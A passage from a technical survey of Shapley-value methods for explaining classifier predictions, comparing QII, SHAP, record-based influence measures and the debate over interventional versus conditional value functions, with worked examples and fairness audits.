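Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 version would have given a different answer because it retrained the classifier on the inputs in $S$ alone and used the new classifier's prediction. A well-trained classifier given only $x_2=1$ would predict 0.8, so $x_2$ would get a credit of 0.15. The 2010 version does not retrain the classifier and gives $x_2$ no credit.

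Sampling avoids going through all $2^d$ sets of inputs. The analyst draws a random order of the inputs and a random synthetic case. Inputs that come before $j$ in the order keep their values from $x$, and inputs after it take theirs from the synthetic case. The analyst runs $f$ twice, once with $j$ at its value in $x$ and once with the synthetic value, and takes the difference. The average difference over many draws converges to the Shapley value of $j$. The method also works for continuous inputs.

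Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose uniform draws to avoid assuming which values matter, but this choice still affects the attributions. In the measles example, an exposed person without immunity has a risk of 0.90. Uniform draws attribute 0.34 of this to exposure and 0.33 to lack of immunity. Draws from a population in which a tenth of people are exposed and a tenth are immune attribute 0.77 to exposure and only 0.05 to lack of immunity, because almost everyone lacks immunity. Exposure and immunity are independent in both cases. The second answer is better for a patient asking why their risk is unusually high.

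### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, take the replacement values from the data. Their example is a moving company that uses software to choose whom to hire. Gender, lifting ability and the hiring decisions are all correlated, so correlations can't show which input the software uses. Which one it uses matters in law, because the company could defend selection by lifting ability as a business necessity. To find out, the analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value. If the software approved 20% of the women before the change and still does, gender has no influence on their approval rate. If the rate rises when the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, lifting ability influences it.

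In general, the influence of input $j$ on some property $Q$ of the classifier's behaviour is

$$\iota(j)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-j},U_j),$$

the value of $Q$ on the real population minus its value after the analyst has replaced $x_j$ in every case with an independent draw from that input's own distribution. $Q$ can be the outcome for one person, the approval rate of a group, or the gap in approval rates between groups.

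Measuring each input's influence on the gap helps to detect redlining. Suppose again that $x_1$ is neighbourhood and $x_2$ is race, and that the model approves an applicant when $x_1=1$. It approves 80% of applicants with $x_2=1$ and 20% of those with $x_2=0$. Randomising race leaves this gap of 60 percentage points unchanged, while randomising neighbourhood closes it. An auditor learns that the model doesn't use race and that neighbourhood produces the whole racial disparity. Datta, Sen and Zick found a similar pattern in a classifier they trained on US census data to predict high incomes, where marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women.

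Randomising one input at a time has the same weakness as before. If a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, changing either input alone does nothing for someone young and poor. This turned out to be common in the census data: of 19,537 people, more than half had no single input with any influence on their outcome. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore randomise whole sets of inputs. The influence of a set $R$ on a prediction $f(x)$ is

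$$w(R)=f(x)-E[f(x_{-R},U_R)].$$

All the values in $U_R$ come from the same record, so the randomised inputs keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on the inputs outside $R$. The Shapley value then divides $w$ among the inputs.

This gives the same result as using the interventional expectation as the value function. Randomising inputs one at a time produces the same synthetic inputs as revealing them in the reverse order. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, the direction makes no difference. In the ten records, $x_1$ again gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.

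Datta, Sen and Zick doubt that additivity, one of Shapley's original axioms, makes sense for influence. They rely instead on Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces the additivity and dummy axioms with a single requirement. If an input adds more to every set in one game than in another, it must get a larger share in the first game. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets this requirement together with symmetry and efficiency.

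To compare their measure with correlations, they trained classifiers on two datasets, with and without gender as an input. One dataset was the census data, and the other was a survey of young Americans, used to predict whether a person had ever been arrested. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Mutual information is a general measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

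| Association of gender with the prediction | Income, gender used | Income, gender removed | Arrests, gender used | Arrests, gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Quantitative Input Influence | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition, so they are not evidence that the measure works. The first two rows show that removing gender hardly changed its association with the predictions, because the classifiers could infer it from other inputs. Results for three other kinds of classifier were similar.

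Datta, Sen and Zick also explain individual predictions. A classifier put a 23-year-old man, whose country was listed as Vietnam, in the low-income class despite his capital gains of more than $14,000. His marital status, family relationship and education had the most influence on this result. He might well suspect his ethnicity or country instead, because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. In the arrest data, a classifier predicted an arrest record for a man with no history of drug use or smoking, and his race, age and gender had the most influence on that prediction.

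The main drawback is computation time. Using 37,000 samples is enough to keep the error below 0.01 with 95% probability. With that many, computing one person's Shapley values took about 7 seconds for logistic regression and 42 minutes for a support vector machine, a slower classifier.

### SHAP as first computed

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee developed SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which became the best-known method of this kind. Their preliminary paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), extends Štrumbelj's method. The full version, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treats an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple one that approximates $f$ around one case:

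$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the value of input $j$ is known and 0 if it is hidden. Six existing methods produce explanations of this form. They include Quantitative Input Influence and LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's answers near the case in question. Lundberg and Lee argue from the uniqueness of the Shapley value that its shares are the right coefficients for all of them.

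An analyst can find these coefficients by regression. The model $g$ has to match $v$ exactly when all inputs are hidden and when all are known. For every other set, the squared error gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

and the best-fitting coefficients are then the Shapley values. In the ten records with independent draws, the exact matches require $\phi_0=0.5$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=0.5$. The two remaining sets have worths $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\{2\})=0.5$, which $\phi_1=0.5$ and $\phi_2=0$ fit without error.

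The independent draws were originally an approximation. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation, which makes $c=0.8$ and gives $x_2$ a share of 0.15. Because conditional expectations are hard to estimate, they compute the interventional expectation instead, treating the inputs as independent. This makes $c=0.5$ and gives $x_2$ a share of 0. SHAP as defined and SHAP as computed therefore treat unused inputs differently, and from 2019 researchers argued over which was right.

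### Counting pairs of records that differ in one input

An analyst who can't query the classifier might look for natural experiments in the records: two cases that agree on every input but one and have different labels. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, build a global measure from such pairs. Let $B$ be the set of observed combinations of values, each with a label $\ell$ of 0 or 1. The influence of input $j$ is

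$$\chi_j=\sum_{a\in B}\ \sum_{b:\,(a_{-j},b)\in B}\bigl|\ell(a_{-j},b)-\ell(a)\bigr|,$$

where $(a_{-j},b)$ is the combination $a$ with its $j$-th value changed to $b$. The inner sum covers only changes that lead to another observed combination, so the measure needs no synthetic inputs.

They derive the formula from axioms, but Shapley's own axioms don't work here. They require that renaming an input's values, for example swapping "male" and "female", leave all influences unchanged. Together with the dummy and additivity axioms, this forces every influence to be zero. Suppose a classifier gives label 1 to exactly one combination of input values. Renaming values can turn it into any other classifier of this kind, so an input $j$ must have the same influence, $u$, in all of them. Now suppose a classifier gives label 1 whenever the other inputs have one particular set of values, whatever the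 value of $j$. Its output doesn't depend on $j$, so $j$ has zero influence. But this classifier is the sum of single-combination classifiers, one for each value of $j$, so by additivity the influence of $j$ is also $u$ times the number of values $j$ can take, and therefore $u=0$. Every other classifier is also a sum of single-combination classifiers, so all influences are zero.

Datta and colleagues replace additivity with another axiom. If two datasets have the same records with one label and different records with the other, an input's influence in the merged dataset must equal the sum of its influences in the two. This leaves $\chi$ as the only possible measure, up to a constant factor. The proof sorts the records into groups within which they differ only in input $j$. Comparisons between groups contribute nothing, by the dummy axiom. Within a group that has $w$ records with label 1 and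 $l$ with label 0, the new axiom makes the influence proportional to $wl$, the number of pairs with different labels.

The product $wl$ is largest when the labels are evenly split, so a larger coefficient can mean less influence. Suppose that a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 returns label 1 when $kx\geq q$. As the coefficient $k$ grows from $q$, the influence rises until $k=2q$, where each label covers half of the input values, and then falls.

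The ten records contain four distinct combinations, each labelled with the prediction $x_1$. Changing $x_1$ changes the label in all four and changing $x_2$ never does, so $\chi_1=4$ and $\chi_2=0$. A weighted version that counts each combination as often as it occurs gives 10 and 0. The measure uses only records, but it gives $x_2$ no influence, as the querying methods do. Any input that the labelling function ignores will score zero, because two records that differ only in that input have the same label.

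If we remove the two mismatched records, only $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ remain. They have different labels but differ in both inputs, so no pair qualifies and both influences are zero. The analyst can't tell this zero from the earlier one, which came from real comparisons that showed no effect. Reporting the number of qualifying pairs next to each influence would help. Datta and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which is severe for data with many inputs because two records almost never agree on all but one input. Later record-based measures such as cohort Shapley avoid it by comparing groups of similar records.

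Datta and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment by producing the records themselves. They studied which adverts Google showed to users with different settings for gender, age and language. They gave each of 1,200 simulated users one of twelve profiles, which combined two genders, three age ranges and two languages. The users repeatedly loaded a BBC news page and received 32,451 adverts. To compare whole sets of adverts, the researchers used a measure of distance instead of the difference between labels. The settings had similar influences, at 0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language. For individual adverts, the highest influence was 0.167, for language on an advert in Spanish that only users with Spanish settings saw. The average influence of language on individual adverts was 0.033.

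The measure found the one advert that it was clearly expected to find, and Datta and colleagues call their results illustrative. They chose the settings and observed the response, so the study was an experiment with query access. It offers little evidence about how the measure would perform on records that an analyst receives without having chosen the settings.

### Six axioms for influence from records

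Sliwinski and colleagues sought a record-based measure for single cases that does not depend on finding near-identical pairs. They first released their monotone influence measures in 2017 and published them at a conference in 2019. The inputs are numbers and the labels are +1 or −1. For a case $x$, the measure returns a vector $\phi(x)$ with one entry per input. A positive entry means that, for cases similar to $x$, raising that input makes the label of $x$ more likely. They require six properties:

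- Shift invariance: adding the same amounts to the inputs of every record changes nothing.
- Rotation and reflection faithfulness: rotating or reflecting the whole dataset rotates or reflects the influence vector in the same way.
- Continuity: the influence varies continuously with the positions of the records.
- Flip invariance: swapping the two labels throughout the dataset changes nothing.
- Monotonicity: a new record with a higher value of input $j$ than $x$ cannot lower the influence of $j$ if it has the same label as $x$, and cannot raise it if it has the other label.
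- Non-bias: if a fair coin decides every label except that of $x$, the expected influence of every input is zero.

They defend monotonicity with the example of a bank that rejects an old applicant. Someone who blames the applicant's age has a stronger case if the bank also rejected older people, and a weaker case if it accepted them.

A measure has all six properties if and only if it has the form

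$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}(y-x)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,s(x,y),$$

where $y$ runs over the other records, $s(x,y)$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ have the same label and −1 if not, and $\alpha$ is any function of distance that is never negative. Each record with the same label pulls the influence vector towards itself, and each record with the other label pushes it away.

The proof begins by adding a record $y$ with the same label as $x$, which changes the influence vector by some vector $l$. If $l$ does not point in the direction of $y-x$, some rotation of the dataset puts $y$ above $x$ on the first axis and makes $l$ negative there. Adding $y$ would then lower the influence on that axis, which would violate monotonicity. So $l$ must be a non-negative multiple of $y-x$, or a non-positive multiple if the labels differ.

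In a dataset of two records, shifts and rotations can turn any pair into any other pair the same distance apart, so the multiple depends only on the distance and on whether the labels agree. The non-bias axiom requires the multiples for equal and different labels to cancel when a coin flip decides the label of $y$, so they have the same size and opposite signs, which gives the formula for two records.

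The proof extends to larger datasets by induction. If a record $y$ is removed, the formula gives the influence vector for the remaining records. Putting $y$ back can only move that vector in the direction $y-x$, so the vector for the full dataset lies on a known line. Removing a different record $z$ gives a second line, in the direction $z-x$. If the lines aren't parallel, they meet only at the sum in the formula, so that sum is the vector for the full dataset. A continuity argument covers the case where the lines are parallel.

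### What the formula gives an unused input

The simplest choice is a constant weight, $\alpha=1$. For the case $(1,1)$ in the ten records, the calculation is:

| Other records | Number | $y-x$ | Same label? | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | $(0,0)$ | yes | $(0,0)$ |
| $(0,0)$ | 4 | $(-1,-1)$ | no | $(4,4)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | $(-1,0)$ | no | $(1,0)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | $(0,-1)$ | yes | $(0,-1)$ |

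The sum is $(5,3)$, so $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, gets three fifths as much influence as $x_1$, which it does use. If the four combinations were equally common, $x_2$ would get zero, so its influence here comes from its correlation with $x_1$. With only the eight matched records, the result is $(4,4)$. For those records, the pair-counting measure gives both inputs zero, while the querying methods still assign all the influence to $x_1$.

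The axioms do not specify the weight function, and the choice of function matters a great deal. The table shows the influences for the same case when $\alpha$ decreases with the distance $r$.

| Weight $\alpha(r)$ | Influence of $x_1$ | Influence of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 5 | 3 |
| $1/r^2$ | 3 | 1 |
| $1/r^4$ | 2 | 0 |
| $1/r^6$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The six axioms permit all four answers, so they do not determine whether $x_2$ has positive, negative or no influence. To guide the choice of weight, Sliwinski and colleagues show that $\phi(x)$ also solves an optimisation problem. $\phi(x)$ points in the direction that best agrees with the directions towards records with the same label and away from the rest, where a record at distance $r$ counts in proportion to $r\,\alpha(r)$. A constant weight therefore favours distant records, $1/r$ treats all records equally and $1/r^2$ favours near ones.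 Sliwinski and colleagues use $1/r^2$ for the images described below.

The measures have a link to voting theory. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure voting power, resembles the Shapley value but averages a player's added worth over all sets of the other players, with equal weight for each set. To apply their formula to a game, Sliwinski and colleagues treat every possible team as a record, with 1 for each member and 0 for everyone else, and use the team's worth as its label. They replace the sign $s$ with the difference in worth, and set $\alpha(r)=1/r$, where $r$ is the number of players by which two teams differ. Summing a player's influence over all teams without that player gives a multiple of the Banzhaf value. With two players, for example, the sum for player 1 is

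$$\tfrac32\bigl[(v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing))+(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\}))\bigr].$$

The pair-counting measure also reduces to the Banzhaf value, up to a constant, when every input has two values and the records contain every combination exactly once. This link is reassuring but narrow, because real records omit some combinations and repeat others.

### Whether the axioms suit the data

The six axioms do not include a dummy axiom, which would require zero influence for any input that cannot affect the output, and the formula violates this requirement. If a classifier approves everybody in the ten records, no input can matter. Yet with constant weight the formula gives each input an influence of −5 for the case $(1,1)$, because the other records have lower values and the same label.

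The non-bias axiom causes this, because random labels can cancel out only if records with the same label as $x$ count as much as records with the other label, even when the other label never occurs. The only measure that satisfies all six axioms and also returns zero whenever all labels are equal is the one that always returns zero. Sliwinski and colleagues criticise an older record-based method, which David Baehrens and others proposed in 2010, for failing both non-bias and monotonicity. That method estimates the probability of a label around $x$ by a weighted average of nearby labels and takes the slope of this estimate as the influence, so it gives zero when all labels are equal. An analyst has to choose between these properties, and for explaining decisions it seems worse to find influence where the decision never varies.

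Rotation faithfulness assumes that a unit of one input is comparable to a unit of another. Rotating a dataset of ages and incomes produces axes that mix years with dollars, and distances between records also depend on the units. Recording $x_2$ in the ten records as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1 would change the constant-weight influences from $(5,3)$ to $(5,30)$, and the unused input would appear to dominate. An analyst should put inputs on a common scale first, but the axioms do not determine which scale.

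Monotonicity requires values with a natural order, so, as Sliwinski and colleagues accept, it does not easily apply to inputs such as profession or ethnicity. Even when values are ordered, low and high values can have the same effect on the output. If a patient with normal blood pressure is healthy and two others, one below normal and one equally far above, are ill, the contributions of the two ill patients cancel and the measured influence of blood pressure is zero.

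### Faces and police risk scores

Images suit the axioms because every pixel has the same brightness scale. Sliwinski and colleagues compared their measure with Baehrens's method and a version of LIME on 12,156 greyscale photographs of faces, half happy and half sad, each 48 by 48 pixels. The pair-counting measure gave every pixel zero influence, since no two photographs differed in only one pixel.

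For one happy face, the monotone measure associated happiness with bright eyebrows, a dark background and a bright mouth with dark corners. Changing the photograph in the direction of the influence vector made the person seem to smile more widely. Baehrens's method gave a similar picture but also associated happiness with dark eyes. LIME gave a more fragmented picture. All three methods failed on a tilted face, probably because most faces in the dataset are upright and there are only 12,156 photographs for 2,304 inputs.

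Sliwinski and colleagues judged the results by eye, so the experiment shows that the vectors can look sensible but does not rank the methods. The experiment also used the photographs' own labels rather than a classifier's decisions, so the influences describe how happy and sad faces differ in this collection.

In their second experiment, which they describe as an analysis of recidivism, Sliwinski and colleagues studied a real algorithm, the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List. It scored people with criminal records from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The dataset has 398,684 records. The researchers measured the influence of the algorithm's eight inputs and of six others that it did not use, including race and sex.

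Because the scores are not binary, the paper replaced the sign $s(x,y)$ with the difference between the scores of $y$ and $x$. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which violates non-bias but still returns zero when all scores are equal. With constant weight, it gives $(5,4)$ on the ten records, which is even more credit for $x_2$. The paper coded race as 1 for people of the same race as the person in question and 0 for everyone else.

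The table shows some of the results for two people, both aged 18.

| Input | Used by the algorithm? | Person with score 346 | Person with score 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, in decades | yes | −66.35 | −52.30 |
| Arrests for violent offences | yes | −0.21 | 133.28 |
| Narcotics arrests | yes | 22.12 | −7.64 |
| Race | no | 38.55 | 25.05 |
| Year of last contact with police | no | 45.32 | 46.20 |

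Some of these results match what was already known about the algorithm. In a 2017 New York Times analysis of its eight inputs, Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur found that age strongly lowered the score. The monotone measure gave the same result in the vast majority of cases. It also agreed closely with Baehrens's method, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94 over more than 8,000 people, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. But both methods use the same records, so they could share the same errors.

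For the person with the lower score, the algorithm never used two of the three inputs assigned the largest influences. Sliwinski and colleagues attribute the influence assigned to race to its correlation with inputs that the algorithm did use. The result may be informative about who receives high scores in Chicago, but it is wrong about which inputs the algorithm uses, and the records alone would not have revealed the mistake. They write that an analyst needs to be able to query the algorithm to establish that race is not an input.

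## The dispute over correlated inputs, 2019 to 2021

In the Chicago data, an input the model did not use got credit because the analysts had only records and could not run the model. SHAP users could run their model, but they still had to choose between the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition and the interventional expectation in its calculations.

In the ten records, the two differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction when only $x_2=1$ is known.

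| Value function | $v(\{2\})$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Both rows follow Shapley's formula exactly.

### The case for intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. An auditor who observes that $x_2=1$ has good reason to expect $x_1=1$ as well. Setting $x_2$ to 1 in the program gives no such reason, because it leaves $x_1$ alone. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone sets. If $Y$ is the model's output, then

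$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{-S})],$$

which is the interventional expectation.

Janzing and colleagues separate an applicant's true characteristics from the values entered into the program. Normally the two match, but an analyst can enter a different race without changing anything about the applicant. Because only the entered values determine the output, the analyst can predict the effect of setting an input without knowing how the inputs affect each other in the world, for example how race affects where people live. The interventional value therefore describes only the program. It does not show what would happen if an applicant really moved to another neighbourhood, since moving might change their other inputs too.

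Because Shapley's dummy axiom applies to $v$ and not to $f$, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, restate it for the model itself. If

$$f(x_i,x_{-i})=f(x_i',x_{-i})$$

for all values $x_i$, $x_i'$ and $x_{-i}$, then input $i$ must get zero. Interventional values always satisfy this unused-input axiom. Conditional values can violate it whenever an unused input is correlated with a used one. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about fairness audits, where a developer who has kept a sensitive input out of a model could wrongly conclude from its conditional value that the model depends on it.

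They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten inputs to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional values also gave credit to the seven unused inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi also show that conditional values are fragile when an analyst computes them directly from records. To find $v(S)$, the analyst averages the predictions over the records that match the case on every input in $S$. If the case has a unique value for every input, fixing any one of them leaves only the case itself. The first input in each order then gets the whole difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, every input gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce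 this result. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions changed with the width of the window, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose it. This is a serious practical problem, but it would disappear if the analyst knew the true conditional expectation.

They prefer to compare the case with a single baseline, $x'$, by setting $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{-S})$. This value function satisfies the unused-input axiom, and they prove that its Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a list of axioms about $f$. In the ten records, a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of 0. The analyst can choose a baseline to suit the person who wants the explanation. For a refused loan applicant, it could have the applicant's age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. When there is no obvious baseline,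 the analyst can average over baselines drawn from the data, which gives the interventional values again.

### The case for staying within the data

The analyst has to run $f$ on synthetic inputs to compute an interventional value. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige give an example from US census data, where independent draws can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) use the term "data manifold" for the region that contains real cases, and argue that a model's output outside it is uncontrolled.

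Two models can therefore treat every real case identically and still get different interventional values. Without the two mismatched records, $f(x)=x_1$ and $g(x)=x_2$ are such a pair. For the case $(1,1)$, the interventional shares are $(0.5,0)$ for $f$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $g$, while the conditional shares are $(0.25,0.25)$ for both. Someone interested in the code will want to know which input the program uses, but everyone the program has assessed would get the same result with either input. Mase and colleagues warn more generally that a model's behaviour at synthetic inputs can misrepresent how it treats real cases.

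Frye and colleagues tested how often this matters on data where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 records with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the records, every input was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model trained to detect the outliers was 100% accurate. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if the first five inputs had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

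The errors came from the synthetic inputs. Combining a record whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 breaks the correlations that make a record normal, so the model classified many of the combinations as outliers. The calculation therefore compared a real outlier with artificial ones. The standard of correctness suits conditional values because it is based on how the data arose rather than how the model reaches its output. Still, few people who ask why a record was flagged would accept an answer that leaves out the inputs that make it unusual.

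The interventional approach can also give odd results for a whole population. Frye and colleagues average the local values for the true class, so that each input's global value is its contribution to the model's accuracy. They trained a network to predict whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, were older than the median age, from measurements that included four weights and three lengths. The interventional approach gave one input a large negative value, as if the model would be more accurate without it, while the conditional approach gave every input a positive value.

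Conditional values have a further property that explains much of their appeal to scientists. Suppose a model is as good as possible, so that $f(x)$ equals the true probability $P(y\mid x)$ of the outcome. Averaging $f$ over the cases that share $x_S$ gives

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=P(y\mid x_S),$$

and $f$ has dropped out of the formula. The conditional value then describes how well each input predicts the outcome, and Frye and colleagues confirmed on survey data about drug use that it closely matched the result of refitting a model on every set of inputs. By the same reasoning, conditional values cannot distinguish one ideal model from another that uses different inputs to make the same predictions.

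### Estimating the conditional expectation

Anyone who accepts this case still has to estimate an average for every set of inputs, usually from records that contain few exact matches. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps SHAP's regression method and changes only how the unknown inputs are drawn. It proposes four ways to draw them given the known inputs, rather than independently of them.

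The simplest assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal, or Gaussian, distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $R$ is the set of unknown inputs, their expected values are

$$E[X_R\mid X_S=x_S]=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),$$

where the subscripts on $\Sigma$ pick out the covariances between the inputs in those sets. If a known input is above its mean, the formula raises the expected values of the inputs that are positively correlated with it. The spread of the unknown inputs has a similar formula, so the analyst can draw them directly.

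Aas and colleagues use a Gaussian copula for inputs whose individual distributions are far from normal. They transform each input to a normal scale, sample on that scale and transform the samples back. A third method, which they call empirical, assumes no particular distribution. It computes the distance $D$ between each training record and the case on the inputs in $S$, and gives the record the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The analyst fills in the case's other inputs from each record, runs $f$ and takes the weighted average. A very large $\sigma$ weights all records equally, so the result is the interventional value.

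The empirical method works well only when $S$ is small, so the fourth approach uses it for sets of up to three inputs and one of the other two methods for larger sets. The table shows the average error for a simulation with ten dependent inputs from a skewed distribution and a model made of decision trees.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| SHAP with independent draws | 1.182 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
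| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |

These errors are distances from the exact conditional Shapley values, so they show how well each method estimates those values, not whether those values are the right ones to estimate. Janzing and colleagues ran a test with the opposite presumption, defining the true contribution of input $j$ in a linear model as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional values came closer to this than conditional values did, both on simulated data and on data from smartphone sensors. This result was equally predictable, because that definition is the interventional value of a linear model.

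Choosing between conditional and interventional values can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions, then sorted these into twelve groups of correlated inputs. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional values and lowered it most according to the interventional ones. They added up the values within each group, which makes conditional values easier to read because the way credit is divided among nearly identical inputs is not very informative.

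Frye and colleagues developed two methods for larger problems. One trains a generator, a neural network that fills in the unknown inputs with plausible values, and then averages $f$ over them. The other uses the regression approach that Olsen and Christensen describe, with a network $g(x_S)$ as the second model. Its training minimises the squared error

$$E\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]$$

over many randomly chosen sets $S$.

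The true conditional expectation minimises this error, so the error also measures how accurate any estimate of $v(S)$ is. For the abalone model it was 0.065 with independent draws, 0.029 with the generator and 0.020 with direct prediction, and the methods ranked in the same order on three other datasets. On the drug data, which have only ten yes-or-no inputs, Frye and colleagues could compute the lowest achievable error, which was 0.0436, and direct prediction reached 0.0441. Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many runs of $f$ as the generator, but the analyst has to retrain it for each model, while one generator works for every model that uses the same data.

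### Objections to both choices

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22. An analyst who chooses interventional values has to evaluate $f$ on cases it was never trained for. For example, if a developer adds the product $x_3=x_1x_2$ as a third input, almost every independent draw of $x_3$ differs from $x_1x_2$. An analyst who chooses conditional values has to model the relationships among all the inputs, which may be harder than explaining the original model, and must also decide which inputs to include.

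That last decision affects the answer even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model returns 1 if two fair coins, A and B, both land heads, and the analyst wants to explain a case where they did. The average prediction is 0.25, and each coin gets half of the remaining 0.75. Now suppose there is also an input C that always equals B.

| Inputs included | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
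|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With C listed, B gets less than half as much influence as A, and B and C together get less than B got without C. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list C would report different influences for the same predictions.

Sundararajan and Najmi also complain that conditional values are not linear in the model, and the same issue lies behind this complaint. In their example, two inputs $x$ and $y$ both equal 5 in one very rare case and are 1 or 2 otherwise. In that case, $y$ gets a credit of about 22.5 from the function $y^2$ when $y$ is the only input, and nothing from the function $x$. But $y$ gets only 13.25 from the sum $y^2+x$, with both inputs included. If both inputs are included throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires. The discrepancy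 comes from using a different list of inputs for the separate functions than for their sum.

Causal knowledge could settle how to divide credit between correlated inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the ten records, if $x_2$ is race, $x_1$ is neighbourhood and race affects where people live, only the order that starts with $x_2$ counts. Race then gets 0.3 and neighbourhood 0.2. If neighbourhood affected race instead, race would get 0.

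On the census data, they trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and put age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs in the ordering. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary conditional values but the largest share of any input under this ordering, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. It is a limitation for an analyst who wants a neutral measure, but the ordinary Shapley value isn't neutral either, since it gives equal weight to orders that put effects before causes.

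Some of their objections apply even when the inputs are independent and the two kinds of value agree. If a model multiplies $d$ independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, $f(x)/d$, even if one is much further from zero than the rest. The equal split is easy to defend, because the expected product stays zero until every input is known, but it does not show which change would move the output most.

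Their other example is a score $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. This is the maximum score, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher $x$ would raise it.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley framework is "ill-suited as a general solution" to measuring importance and call for methods designed for specific uses. Their examples show that a Shapley value is not advice about what to change, but not that it is useless to someone who has a clear question and knows which value function answers it.

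### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who included the creators of SHAP, replied that interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", and that the choice between them depends on the application. They used linear models, $f(x)=b+\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, where the difference is easy to see.

With the interventional expectation, every unknown input contributes its mean. Revealing $x_i$ replaces $\beta_i\mu_i$ with $\beta_ix_i$, whatever else is known, so the Shapley value is

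$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

With the conditional expectation, revealing $x_i$ also changes what the analyst expects of every unknown input correlated with it. For Gaussian inputs, the formula used by Aas and colleagues gives these changes, and the Shapley value becomes

$$\phi_i=\beta\,T_i\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\beta$ is the row of coefficients and $T_i$ is a matrix that averages the changes over all orders. $T_i$ depends only on the covariances. Computing it exactly involves every set of inputs, but the analyst has to do so only once to explain any number of cases.

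For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the result is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

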